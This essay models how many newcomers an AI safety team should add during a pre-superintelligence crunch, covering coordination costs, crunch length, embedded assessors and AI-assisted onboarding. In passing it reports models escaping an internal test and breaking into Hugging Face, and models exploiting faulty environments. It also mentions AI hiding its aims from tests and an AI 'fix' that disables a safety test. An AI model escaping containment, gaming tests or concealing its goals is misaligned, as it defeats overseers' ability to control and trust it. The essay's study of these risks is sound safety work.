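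The answer is so sensitive to the inputs that measuring them may add more than hiring does. Suppose a company thinks the mentoring load is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If it hires 15 people without finding out which, it gains 12.6 staff-months at the low load and loses 5.4 at the high one, for an average gain of 3.6. If it measures the load before the crunch, it can hire 35 people when the load is low, for a gain of 18.9, and none when it is high, for an average gain of about 9.5. Measuring therefore adds nearly 6 staff-months, which is more than the 3.6 expected from hiring 15 people without measuring. Real uncertainty would be less stark, and the load might rise in a crunch, when everyone is busy.

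The formula leaves out some of the problems newcomers cause. Shape of Code noted that recording every conversation between newcomers and their colleagues would still miss the delay to others who are waiting for those colleagues' work. The formula also leaves out errors. *Software-Engineering Process Simulation Model (SEPS)* (Lin, Abdel-Hamid and Sherif, 1992) described a simulation from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which mistakes become more frequent when a team has many inexperienced members or is behind schedule. Undetected mistakes from one stage then cause more in the next. A surge would leave the team both inexperienced and behind schedule, which is a reason to use a lower number than the formula gives.

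### Does every pair really cost the same?

The weakest part of the formula is the fixed overhead per pair, because it gives every safety team the same ideal size. With the central values, the best number of newcomers is 55.5 minus the number of experienced members, so a team of 30 would add 25 or 26 people and a team of 50 would add 5 or 6.

For a team of 80, the model gives no newcomers, because each would contribute 1.65 staff-months but coordinating with the 80 people already there would take 2.4. A team of 200, roughly Olson's count for OpenAI's safety staff, would spend half its time on coordination, and a team of about 400 would spend all of it. Real organisations of that size get work done, so their members can't all be coordinating with one another.

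Cook objected to this kind of formula for the same reason. In *Optimal team size*, he wrote that the lines of communication in a real project are not the simple trees of an organisation chart, but "neither are they complete graphs", in which everyone talks to everyone else. Gote and colleagues found support for this in the records of open-source projects. As teams grew, a smaller share of the possible pairs of members edited each other's code. Output per person also seemed to fall more steeply with team size where people edited the code of many colleagues, although this was statistically clear for only two of the eight output measures.

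Concentrating the work also seems to help. According to Gut and Goldman, Murić and colleagues found that projects with fewer than 20 contributors were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and the others contributed occasionally. Many pairs in such a team would rarely need to talk.

The assumption is less absurd for 40 people, who may share one set of tools and attend the same meetings. The 0.005 figure is also an average over close collaborators and people who barely speak. But that average should fall as the team grows. A newcomer might coordinate closely with ten colleagues and hardly at all with the other thirty, in which case 1.2 staff-months may be far too high.

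The size at which a team's total output stops rising depends on how each person's communication time grows with the team. Shape of Code's *Maximum team size before progress begins to stall* (2018) compares several assumptions about this growth. In one example, each member spends a tenth of their time on each colleague, and output stops rising at about five people. The limit is about ten if communication time grows more slowly, with the 0.8 power of team size, or if people spend most of that time with a few colleagues and very little with the rest.

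We can put the same shapes into the formula, adjusted so that the original 40 people still spend about 10 percent of their time on coordination. With the 0.8 power, the best number of newcomers rises to 27 and the gain to 7.6 staff-months. If people talk mostly to a few colleagues, the best number is 19 and the gain is 4.7 staff-months. All three versions describe the original team equally well and differ only in what happens when it grows. Shape of Code reports no known data that would show which is closest to the truth.

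Di Penta, Harman and colleagues, in *The Effect of Communication Overhead on Software Maintenance Project Staffing*, ran a similar comparison on records from two real projects. One was a large project to fix the year-2000 date problem in a financial company's software, divided into 84 independent packages of work. They simulated it with 35 to 55 staff, used a computer search to assign people to small teams, and set communication overhead at 5 percent of the work in each package. Going from 35 people to 46 shortened the project by 16 days if every pair in a team had to communicate, and by 22 days if the overhead grew only with the logarithm of team size, as it might in a well-organised hierarchy. Adding people beyond 46 gave no further improvement when every pair had to communicate, but with logarithmic overhead, going up to 55 people cut the time from 133 days to 126.

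These simulated projects had their full staff from the start, so the results don't cover late arrivals. The search also limited communication overhead by using teams that averaged fewer than two people. As that overhead rose, the search divided the staff into more, smaller teams. The formula for the safety team doesn't allow this division, so every newcomer has to coordinate with everyone.

Other evidence suggests that the model assumes too little time lost to communication. Lin and colleagues drew on interviews and published studies to estimate that a person in a team of *S* people works at 1.03*e*<sup>−0.02*S*</sup> of their normal rate. By that rule, a team of 40 loses more than half its time to communication, and total output is highest at 50 people. Adding 15 fully trained people would raise output by only 2 percent, far too little to make up for three months of teaching. If a safety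 team followed this rule, the best number of newcomers would be zero. But the rule also implies that a team of 100 produces less than a team of 40, so it has the same problem with large teams as the model's loss of time per pair.

Hoess and colleagues fitted curves that let the loss per person become steeper as teams grow to data from their ten open-source projects. Their coefficients imply that total output peaks at roughly 70 to 95 people measured by functions changed, and at 33 to 46 measured by Halstead effort, an estimate of mental work. Total commits have no peak. In the original data for the same projects, none of the three measures peaks below about a thousand people. A limit near 55 people is therefore possible, but it appears only in some of the measures and only in data from rebuilt code.

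### The same surge under the power rule

The rule from Gote's 201 projects avoids the problem with large teams, because another trained person always adds something. For a team of 40, the rule implies that 15 more fully trained people would raise output by 17 to 23 percent, less than the 32 percent implied by the formula's coordination loss per pair. But the formula applies that loss from a newcomer's first day, when they produce almost nothing.

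In the surge version of the power rule, each newcomer loses the team 0.3 staff-months during ramp-up. After that, newcomers together add three-quarters of what the same number of fully trained people would, less 0.1 staff-months a month each for supervision. The team loses no time to coordination in the first three months. The two power-rule columns use the larger and smaller losses that Gote and colleagues found among teams with similar patterns of collaboration.

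| Newcomers | Net gain with a cost per pair | Net gain, power rule, larger loss | Net gain, power rule, smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 11.3 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| 40 | −5.4 | 12.4 | 26.2 |

The two descriptions of coordination give similar gains for five newcomers, but the gains diverge as more people join. If each pair of people needs time to coordinate, coordination limits the surge to 15 or 16 people. Under the power rule, the gain is still rising at 40 newcomers, so the team's capacity to teach sets the limit. A company that relied on the power rule to hire 40 people could gain 26 staff-months if that rule was right, or lose 5 if the per-pair description was right.

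The power-rule figures are probably too high, because newcomers who are still learning take part in meetings and ask people to adapt their plans. If the full loss from a larger team applied from the first day, 15 newcomers would reduce output by 6.5 to 18.5 staff-months. That estimate is too pessimistic, because it counts part of the ramp-up loss twice. The true figure should be between the two estimates, but the data don't show where.

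Even in the more generous version of the model, with the other inputs at their central values, the first newcomer stops adding anything when ramp-up reaches 4.4 to 4.8 months. The threshold is 3.6 months in the version that includes an overhead for each pair. A capable person new to the field would still reduce the team's total output in the more generous version.

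## How does the answer change with the length of the crunch?

Hiring reduces the total work done if the crunch is shorter than five months, and the central case is only one month longer than that. At nine months, the best number of newcomers reaches the mentoring cap. The table keeps the other central values and assumes that everyone starts on the first day.

| Length of crunch | Best number of newcomers | Net gain (staff-months) | Share of the original team's working time |
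|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 months | 0 (the first one breaks even) | 0 | 0% |
| 6 months | 15 or 16 | 3.6 | 1.5% |
| 7 months | 26 | 12.0 | 4.3% |
| 8 months | 34 | 23.5 | 7.3% |
| 9 months | 40 (the mentoring cap) | 36.9 | 10.3% |
| 12 months | 40 (the mentoring cap) | 79.2 | 16.5% |

In a three-month crunch, newcomers would spend the whole time learning. Fifteen of them would take up about 15 staff-months, an eighth of the team's working time. In a year-long crunch, the team would gain from as many as 53 newcomers if it could teach them.

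### Why the number rises so steeply

Lengthening the crunch from six months to seven makes room for 10 or 11 more newcomers. All newcomers are fully trained by the extra month, so each adds 0.65 staff-months during it and uses 0.2 on coordinating with the 40 experienced members, for a net gain of 0.45. In a six-month crunch, each newcomer is worth only 0.03 staff-months less than the one before, so once the first is clearly worth hiring, many others are too.

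The number would rise more gradually in a real surge, because newcomers take different amounts of time to ramp up and so become worth adding at different crunch lengths. With the other inputs at their central values, the first newcomer breaks even when the crunch lasts one and two-thirds times as long as their ramp-up. That is two and a half months for an engineer from the same company who needs six weeks to ramp up, and ten months for someone new to the field who needs six months.

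The steep rise doesn't depend on the doubtful figure for time spent per pair. Under the power rule with the larger loss, the best number of newcomers goes from 0 to 40 as the crunch lengthens from about four months to about five. In a nine-month crunch, 40 newcomers add about 37 staff-months by either method. The two methods differ most for crunches of four to eight months. By both methods, a three-month crunch is too short for newcomers to help if they need three months to learn the work.

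### Time lost before the first day

These lengths run from the newcomers' first day at work, so a company has to subtract the time it takes to decide, recruit and wait for people to arrive. A one-month delay in a six-month crunch leaves five months, which eliminates the gain. With a two-month delay, 15 newcomers would reduce the team's output by about 9 staff-months. Longer crunches leave more room for delay. In a nine-month crunch, a two-month delay lowers the best number of newcomers from 40 to 26 and the gain from 37 staff-months to 12.

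Two months is a realistic delay for an outside hire, since Google DeepMind's safety team has said its hiring process usually takes at least that long. A month's notice would make it three. Interviews also take up experienced members' time. At the earlier estimate of a quarter of a staff-month per hire, the best number of newcomers in a six-month crunch falls from 15 or 16 to 7, and the gain falls to 0.8 staff-months, even if nobody arrives late. Taking engineers from elsewhere in the company avoids most of the delay and interviewing, which is another reason to take them first.

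Governments face longer delays. According to the 2025 report on bringing AI experts into the US government in a crisis, which LawAI republished from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, even expedited legal routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret security clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to specially restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Setting up computers, badges and accounts normally takes another few weeks. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that the holder can do little useful work.

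The conflict-of-interest rules can apply as soon as an employee receives company shares or options, even unvested ones. The government relaxes some rules for temporary staff who serve up to 130 days a year and lets them keep their usual salary. But criminal law still forbids them to work on matters that would directly affect their own finances. One of the more flexible routes excludes employees of for-profit companies, where many of the relevant experts work.

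An AI company wouldn't normally need government clearances for its recruits, but it could still have trouble borrowing staff. According to the report, employers may resist lending people in a crisis because that is when their skills are most valuable. In an AI crunch, several companies and outside testing organisations might want the same few people at once, so staff whom a company had planned to borrow from a rival or a nonprofit could be unavailable.

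### What earlier preparation buys

The report's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would keep their ordinary jobs, but the government would check and clear them in advance and call them up when needed. The government could also sign contracts before a crisis, since a new contract of the relevant kind generally takes several months or more to set up, while an order under an existing one takes weeks, or at most a month or two. Former officials warned that civilian reserves are especially prone to coordination failures, because members come from different institutions and have rarely worked together. The report therefore suggests joint exercises, perhaps twice a year.

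A company could keep a similar list of its own engineers, former fellows and outside researchers. It could interview them, agree terms and prepare their accounts before it needed them. This would shorten the delay but not the ramp-up. In the nine-month example above, removing a two-month delay would add 25 staff-months.

Training them in advance as well would help more. Suppose two months of training cut the remaining ramp-up from three months to one. The best number of newcomers would then be 40 even in a three-month crunch, with a gain of about 12 staff-months. In a six-month crunch, those 40 people would add about 55 staff-months, compared with 3.6 for 15 untrained newcomers.

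At the central mentoring load, two months of training also takes 0.6 staff-months of experienced members' time per person, or 24 for the whole group if they produce nothing useful while they learn. If the crunch then lasts only three months, the team has used 24 staff-months to gain 12, which is worthwhile only if an hour in the crunch is worth about two hours beforehand. If the crunch lasts six months, the team gains at least as much time as it used, even if all hours count equally.

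Training also goes out of date as a company changes its models and tools. Someone who learned the work a year ago might need several more weeks of help, and repeated exercises would use more of the team's time. A small reserve that practises often may therefore be better than a long list of people who once attended a course.

### How long might a crunch last?

Most forecasts estimate how long AI would take to go from automating AI research, or a large part of it, to far exceeding human ability. A safety team's crunch could be much shorter, because it starts only when the company recognizes the problem and may end when a dangerous model goes into use.

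Cotra's default of about 12 months is a forecast of this kind. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, she said she would vote to make the transition at least ten times longer. She would rather capabilities rose gradually over that time than stopped for a decade and then jumped.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, expects a similar pace. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, his median estimate was four or five years' worth of AI progress in the year after AI matches the top human experts at AI research. He thought AI that could beat every human at any job would probably follow within a year of full automation. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had long doubted this because he expected shortages of computing power and data from human experts to hold progress back. By the end, he thought Greenblatt had made a good case that such a speed-up was plausible.

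Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reached a comparable estimate from historical data in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The result depends on whether a research workforce of ever better AI grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. A measure called *r* compares the two, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

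The transition may well also be slowed by the time it takes to train a new model, which can be three months or more. It is unclear how far developers can avoid this by improving an existing model. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, has since included training time in its own simulations, and this made very fast transitions less likely in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). To allow for other unknown delays, one of the forecasters also set a minimum, in a quarter of the simulated cases, of six months between the automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work.

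AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had earlier put probabilities on a longer stretch, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30 percent chance of this taking less than a year and a 60 percent chance of it taking less than three. The model alone gave 26 and 43 percent, and Lifland raised both figures partly because the model left out the automation of chip design and production. Outside this group, most participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treated an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, but they differed greatly on when it would happen and how fast.

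Governments might also slow the transition down on purpose. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2040: Plan A*, his team's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. The agreement would replace a race with about a decade of slower, more open development. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably be too short to make superintelligence safe. A capable AI could hide its real aims, so tests might miss the most dangerous failures, and developers might have to stop and repeat training several times. But he and his co-authors think this plan, or something like it, has only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

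With a decade available, a company could grow in stages and would have little reason to hire in one surge.

A crunch of about a year would leave enough time for a surge that fills every mentoring place, if the company acts at once. If managers take three months to agree that the crunch has begun and another three to bring people in, newcomers have only six months left, and the best number is back to 15 or 16. So even under the longer forecasts, the best surge may be small, or none at all.

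### Hiring at the first warning or waiting

For crunches of three months or more, the gain from a given number of newcomers rises linearly with the length of the crunch. A company that must fix the number of newcomers at the start can therefore plan for the average length. If three and nine months are equally likely, the best number and the expected gain are the same as for a six-month crunch.

A real company can also wait for more evidence, since early signs are often ambiguous. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its R&D work done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. A manager could take that increase as the start of a crunch or as one more step in a long trend.

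Suppose a warning has an even chance of being right. If it is right, the deadline is nine months away. If it is wrong, there is no urgent work. The company finds out which after three months, when a real crunch would have six months left, and lets the newcomers go if the warning was wrong. In the last row of the table, the company has trained 15 reservists for two months before the warning, which took 9 staff-months.

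| Choice | Gain if the warning is right | Gain if it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 40 at once | 36.9 | −47.7 | −5.4 |
| Hire 15 at once | 22.3 | −15.1 | 3.6 |
| Wait, then hire 15 if the warning was right | 3.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Wait, then call up 15 trained reservists | 17.1 | −9.0 | 4.1 |

Hiring 15 people immediately gains twice as much on average as waiting, although half the time it wastes 15 staff-months. Hiring 40 immediately has the best result if the warning is right and by far the worst if it is wrong. The reserve does slightly better than early hiring on average and risks less. Its advantage would grow if the same people could respond to several warnings.

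The choice depends on the even odds, which are invented. Hiring 15 people at once is better than waiting if the warning is more than about 45 percent likely to be right. At 70 percent, the company should hire 28 at once. Below a third, hiring even one person early would lose the team time on average.

Recruitment delays weaken the case for waiting. If it takes a month to bring people in, those hired after the three-month wait arrive with five months left and add nothing, while the 15 hired at the first warning still add 3 staff-months on average.

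Managers may wait too long even when the odds favour acting. Wiblin said that if he ran a large fund, he could imagine dithering for a long time for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra agreed, and added that organisations have approval processes suited to ordinary decisions. At the grant-maker where she then worked, a proposal could pass through two to four layers of staff. A company could avoid some of this delay by agreeing beforehand which evidence would trigger hiring and who could approve it.

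The example probably overstates the loss from a false alarm, because it assumes that the company dismisses people just as they finish learning. If it kept the 15 early newcomers on ordinary safety work, they would make up for the time spent on them about five and a half months after starting. The company would still pay their salaries, but a team that was already short of people might have wanted to hire them anyway.

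## Which safety work can be handed to newcomers?

A newcomer who grades test results has less to discuss with colleagues than one who changes how the company trains its models. The calculations so far leave out this difference because they use the same coordination time for every pair of people. A company could take on more newcomers, and gain more from each, if it gave them work that the rest of the team rarely needs to discuss.

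### Six kinds of work

The table lists safety work from easiest to hardest to hand over. Frontier companies don't appear to publish such a ranking, so the order is a judgement, based partly on what they have already let outsiders do.

| Task | What a newcomer must know | Who must check the result | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating a result | The method, and how to run the company's models | The original researcher | Usually a few wasted days, since a mismatch prompts a second look |
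| Running and grading evaluations | The test, its grading rules and how a model might cheat | An experienced evaluator, for a sample | A dangerous model may pass |
| Sorting incident reports | What normal behaviour looks like, and whom to alert | An experienced member, for serious cases and a sample of the rest | Nobody acts on a real warning |
| Building test environments | The tools a model can use, and how models exploit badly written tasks | An experienced engineer, for each environment | A wrong test result, or a badly trained model |
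| Changing production training | The training code, and how a change affects the model's other abilities | Engineers from several teams | An expensive repeat, or a new fault in the model |
| Judging whether a model is safe to deploy | The results of all the other work, and how far to trust each | Senior staff and outside reviewers | Possibly a catastrophe |

Replication is the first work to hand to newcomers because they can compare their answer with an existing one. It still takes some of the original researcher's time. When Hoess and colleagues repeated the analysis of open-source projects, they needed one of the original researchers to help them rebuild missing code.

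Outsiders already do a lot of evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups used their own methods to look for deception, hacking ability and skill at planning laboratory work, among other risks.

But the tests that are easiest to hand over may miss the worst problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Newcomers who test models during training have to learn more about how the company trains its models and consult the people who train them.

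METR and Redwood Research later sent people to OpenAI to investigate the break-in. Their visit grew from two planned days to six, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The investigators had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They also had to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and request a fuller set of transcripts. Newcomers who sort incident reports would similarly need access to someone who knows where the records came from.

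A test environment is a simulated workplace in which a model attempts tasks. If a newcomer builds a faulty one, the team may get a wrong result, which it can correct later. But if the company also trains a model in that environment, the model can learn to exploit the fault. Anthropic screens its training environments, and people review those that its models rate as most likely to encourage power-seeking. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has still trained models on some faulty environments. Newcomers should probably start with environments used only for testing.

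Production training is harder to separate from other work. MATS Research found that frontier companies treat it as a different job from safety research, because a change must improve one behaviour without making the model worse at others, such as coding or following instructions. The person making the change may need to consult the people responsible for each of those abilities.

Judging whether a model is safe depends on all the other work, and even well-informed experts can disagree. METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A senior newcomer could look for gaps in such an argument within weeks, but would be poorly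 placed to make the final decision.

### What outsiders have contributed

Bug bounties are the easiest to separate from the team's other work, because a company pays outsiders only when they report a real weakness in its systems. OpenAI's top reward is now $172,000 (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). Bounties need almost no mentoring, and neither do public red-teaming programmes, which invite people to find ways to make a model misbehave. But staff have to sort the submissions, and figures for how long this takes are hard to find. If one report in 20 is useful and each takes half an hour to check, finding a useful one takes ten hours of staff time.

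Some outsiders work more closely with company staff. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a security sprint in which researchers from the firm Cathedral would test its defences alongside its own teams. Several companies have also begun to host embedded assessors, who work inside the company but remain employees of another organisation. The table lists six assessments for which the number of people or the length is public.

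| Assessors and host | People and time | Task |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Testing part of the system that monitors AI agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | A team for six days | Investigating the break-in at Hugging Face |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | About 2.5 full-time people for eleven weeks | Estimating how much faster AI development has become |
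| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people | Assessing risks |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months | Checking whether models try to undermine their safeguards |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A team for six weeks | Reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |

One METR employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, so a skilled outsider can do useful work within three weeks if the task is narrow enough.

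METR's longer assessment gives some idea of how much time the host company spends. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. If each took two hours of an employee's time, including preparation, the total was 30 hours, compared with about 1,100 hours of METR's own work. That is a load of 0.03, a tenth of the value assumed for a newcomer. But the interviews took only part of the time Anthropic spent. Charnock and colleagues warn that setting up and supporting an assessment can also take time from engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers. To reach a load of 0.3, Anthropic's employees would have had to spend about 30 hours a week on the assessment.

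The six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information. Anthropic also used its right to redact METR's November report on the longer assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Checking for sensitive information protects secrets and takes staff time, but it doesn't test whether the work is correct.

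OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, each with a fairly separate piece of work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for Apollo's team, including whether training encourages models to subvert their safeguards and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

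The companies control these pieces closely. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, decides whether to grant further access, and reviews the report before publication. Apollo Research can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

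Critics think such limits will make the work worse. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

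The same trade-off applies to newcomers. A company can reduce coordination by restricting whom newcomers talk to, but then they may never learn that a colleague has already tried an approach or that a test they are using is broken.

### Why assessors are a poor guide to hiring

Assessors come from organisations that have already hired and trained them and that continue to manage them. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that METR had already worked on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year. A newcomer hired from a fellowship or another field would need much more help.

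Assessors also need to be independent of the company, so they can't take over whatever task is most urgent. Their findings may create work for the safety team, which has to respond to them. Goodfire is most like an ordinary addition to the team, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work.

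The arrangements also took time to set up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access for outside evaluators on 12 September. OpenAI signed the agreements on 16 November, and Transluce's team was due to start in early December, nearly three months after the promise. A company that took that long in a six-month crunch would have just over three months left.

It is too early to know what OpenAI's new assessors will produce. The largest groups at either company have only six people, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if 15 or 40 arrived together. Neither company has said what its own staff would otherwise have done with the time they spent helping.

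### The best number when work separates

In the model, work that is easier to separate has a lower overhead per pair, *k*. The table changes only *k* from its central value of 0.005, for a six-month crunch and a team of 40.

| Monthly cost per pair, *k* | Minutes per pair | Best number of newcomers | Net gain (staff-months) | Share of the original team's working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 40 (the mentoring cap) | 51.7 | 22% |
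| 0.002 | 19 | 40 (the mentoring cap) | 37.4 | 16% |
| 0.003 | 29 | 40 (the mentoring cap) | 23.2 | 10% |
| 0.004 | 38 | 29 | 10.3 | 4% |
| 0.005 | 48 | 15 or 16 | 3.6 | 1.5% |
| 0.006 | 58 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.007 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Adding twenty minutes a month to the time each pair spends coordinating (*k*) would lower the estimate from 15 newcomers to none, and subtracting twenty would raise it to as many as the team can teach. Nobody has measured *k* in a safety team. It covers only pairs that include a newcomer, so even a close-knit team could have a low *k* for a surge if it chose separable work. In the open-source data, most pairs in a large team never edited each other's code.

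The table assumes that there is enough separable work for all the newcomers. After ramp-up, 40 newcomers would produce 30 staff-months of work a month, three-quarters as much as the original team. If the team could find only 10 staff-months of suitable evaluations, replications and report sorting each month, 13 newcomers could do almost all of it. The other 27 would have to take on work that needs more discussion or matters less.

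### Three groups of five

A company can also reduce the number of pairs of people who have to coordinate. In the central case, where 15 newcomers coordinate with everyone on the team, the gain is only 3.6 staff-months.

Suppose instead that the company divides the newcomers into three groups of five and gives each group a separate task, such as testing for one kind of dangerous ability. Each group has one experienced contact, and its members coordinate only with that person and one another. Five newcomers form 10 pairs among themselves and 5 with their contact, so the three groups create 45 new pairs. Over six months, coordination within these pairs takes 1.35 of the 24.75 staff-months the newcomers contribute, which leaves a gain of 23.4 staff-months.

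| Arrangement of 15 newcomers | New pairs | Coordination cost (staff-months) | Net gain (staff-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone deals with everyone | 705 | 21.15 | 3.6 |
| Three groups of five, one contact each | 45 | 1.35 | 23.4 |

The gain is six and a half times as large with the same people and the same staff time per pair. By the same calculation, eight such groups would absorb 40 newcomers and gain 62.4 staff-months, so the team's capacity to teach would again be the limit.

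The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that one contact could not teach five newcomers, even full time. At a mentoring load of 0.3 each, they need one and a half experienced people. With two contacts per group, the number of new pairs rises to 60 and the gain falls only slightly, to about 23 staff-months. After ramp-up, supervising a group still takes half of one person's time.

Contacts can also hold up the work when they are busy or away. If one contact were unavailable for two weeks and five trained newcomers could do nothing in the meantime, the team would lose 1.9 staff-months. A second contact would make this less likely. The contacts would probably also be among the people the rest of the team needs most, so an hour of their time may be worth more than the average hour counted in the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a dedicated liaison for assessors,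 as other industries do. A liaison could arrange access and pass on questions, but somebody with technical knowledge would still have to answer them.

The calculation leaves out the time needed to check the groups' work and combine it. Groups that rarely talk may build incompatible tools or test for the same weakness twice. The 15 newcomers produce 42.75 staff-months of work before any deductions. If checking and combining that work takes a fifth as long as producing it, the gain falls from 23.4 staff-months to about 15. At 46 percent, the gain is no larger than when everyone deals with everyone, and at 55 percent it disappears. Replications and evaluations with clear grading rules should stay well below these levels. Changes to production training could easily exceed them, because engineers would have to test each group's changes together with everyone else's.

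## Does AI assistance raise or lower the number?

AI tools can help newcomers learn the work faster, which raises the number a team can usefully add. The tools can also lower that number by making experienced members' time more valuable and giving those members more work to check. The central estimate of three months for ramp-up comes mostly from studies that predate these tools, so it may already be too long.

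### Days to the tenth pull request

DX, a software-measurement company, tracks how long new engineers take to merge their tenth pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review before it is merged. According to its report *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise*, engineers at six multinational companies who used AI every day took 49 days, while weekly users took 73.5, monthly users 84 and non-users 91. An update covering 400 companies, *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (2026), puts the average for daily users at 33 days in April 2026, down from 39 in late 2025.

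DX sells this kind of measurement. The new hires also chose how much to use AI, so those who used it daily may have been more able or joined teams with simpler code. Reaching a tenth merged pull request is also a doubtful measure of learning. After onboarding, daily users merged 1.3 pull requests a week and non-users 0.65. If they had worked at those rates from the first day, they would have reached their tenth after 54 and 108 days, a ratio close to the one DX found. The gap could therefore appear even if AI users produced changes twice as fast but learned no faster. In that case, AI would raise newcomers' output during ramp-up, but they might need just as much teaching.

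Microsoft reports a larger effect on an earlier milestone. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes FirstMate, an AI tool that sets up a new hire's working environment, finds documents and explains how the code fits together. FirstMate cut the time to a first pull request by 65 percent. *EngThrive* doesn't give the number of users or the comparison group, and a first pull request may only correct a typo.

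But even trivial early changes may help. A Microsoft organisation of about 4,000 developers gave some new hires an easy first task. They made their first pull request 30 percent sooner, and over the next year they made 23 percent more pull requests than a control group. Houck and colleagues think the benefit came from setting up the tools and going through a review. But in the older Microsoft study by Rastogi and colleagues, the date of a first check-in predicted poorly how long ramp-up took. An early start may teach people the tools but not much about the product.

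### Speed and understanding

A newcomer with an AI tool can merge a working change to code they don't understand. In ordinary software, tests and users often expose mistakes. In safety work, a newcomer might ask an AI to repair a test that keeps failing, and the repair might stop the test from detecting the behaviour it was built to find. DX's metric would count ten such changes as a completed ramp-up. DX warns that its figure doesn't measure the quality of the changes, the rework they cause or how deeply new hires understand the system.

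One small experiment did test understanding. Kara, İsmail and colleagues (2026), in *LACY*, studied five developers at Beko, a home appliance maker, who were about to take over a finance program written in 2007. Each developer followed two code tours, which walk a reader through a program with step-by-step explanations. An AI drafted both tours, and an expert edited one of them. The developers scored 83 percent on quizzes after the expert-edited tours and 57 percent after the AI-only ones.

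The difference may be smaller than it looks. The expert who prepared the guided tours also prepared the quizzes, so the questions probably favoured the points those tours emphasised. A second expert, who didn't know which tour each developer had taken, listened to them explain the code and rated them almost equally, at 79 percent after guided tours and 76.8 percent after AI-only ones. The developers only mildly agreed that the expert's contribution made a tour more valuable. Kara and colleagues thought this was because they had failed to notice what the AI-only tours left out, but the second expert's ratings suggest they may not have missed much.

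Still, some knowledge isn't in the code for an AI to find. Beko's IT director estimated that about 20 percent of the code handles the critical business logic and said that AI can't tell which 20 percent. A safety team's records have similar gaps, such as an old result that everyone has stopped trusting but nobody has corrected.

Recorded explanations would suit a surge because many people need the same ones at once. An expert took about 30 minutes to make a guided tour of the code, compared with 20 to explain it in person. For 15 newcomers, the tour would take half an hour of expert time instead of five hours. The two Beko experts estimated that they spent 20 to 40 hours on each new hire. If they spread those hours over the two months that new hires there typically need guidance, the mentoring load was only 0.06 to 0.13. The full load was higher because other colleagues helped too, but these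 estimates are a reason to suspect that 0.3 is too high for some kinds of work.

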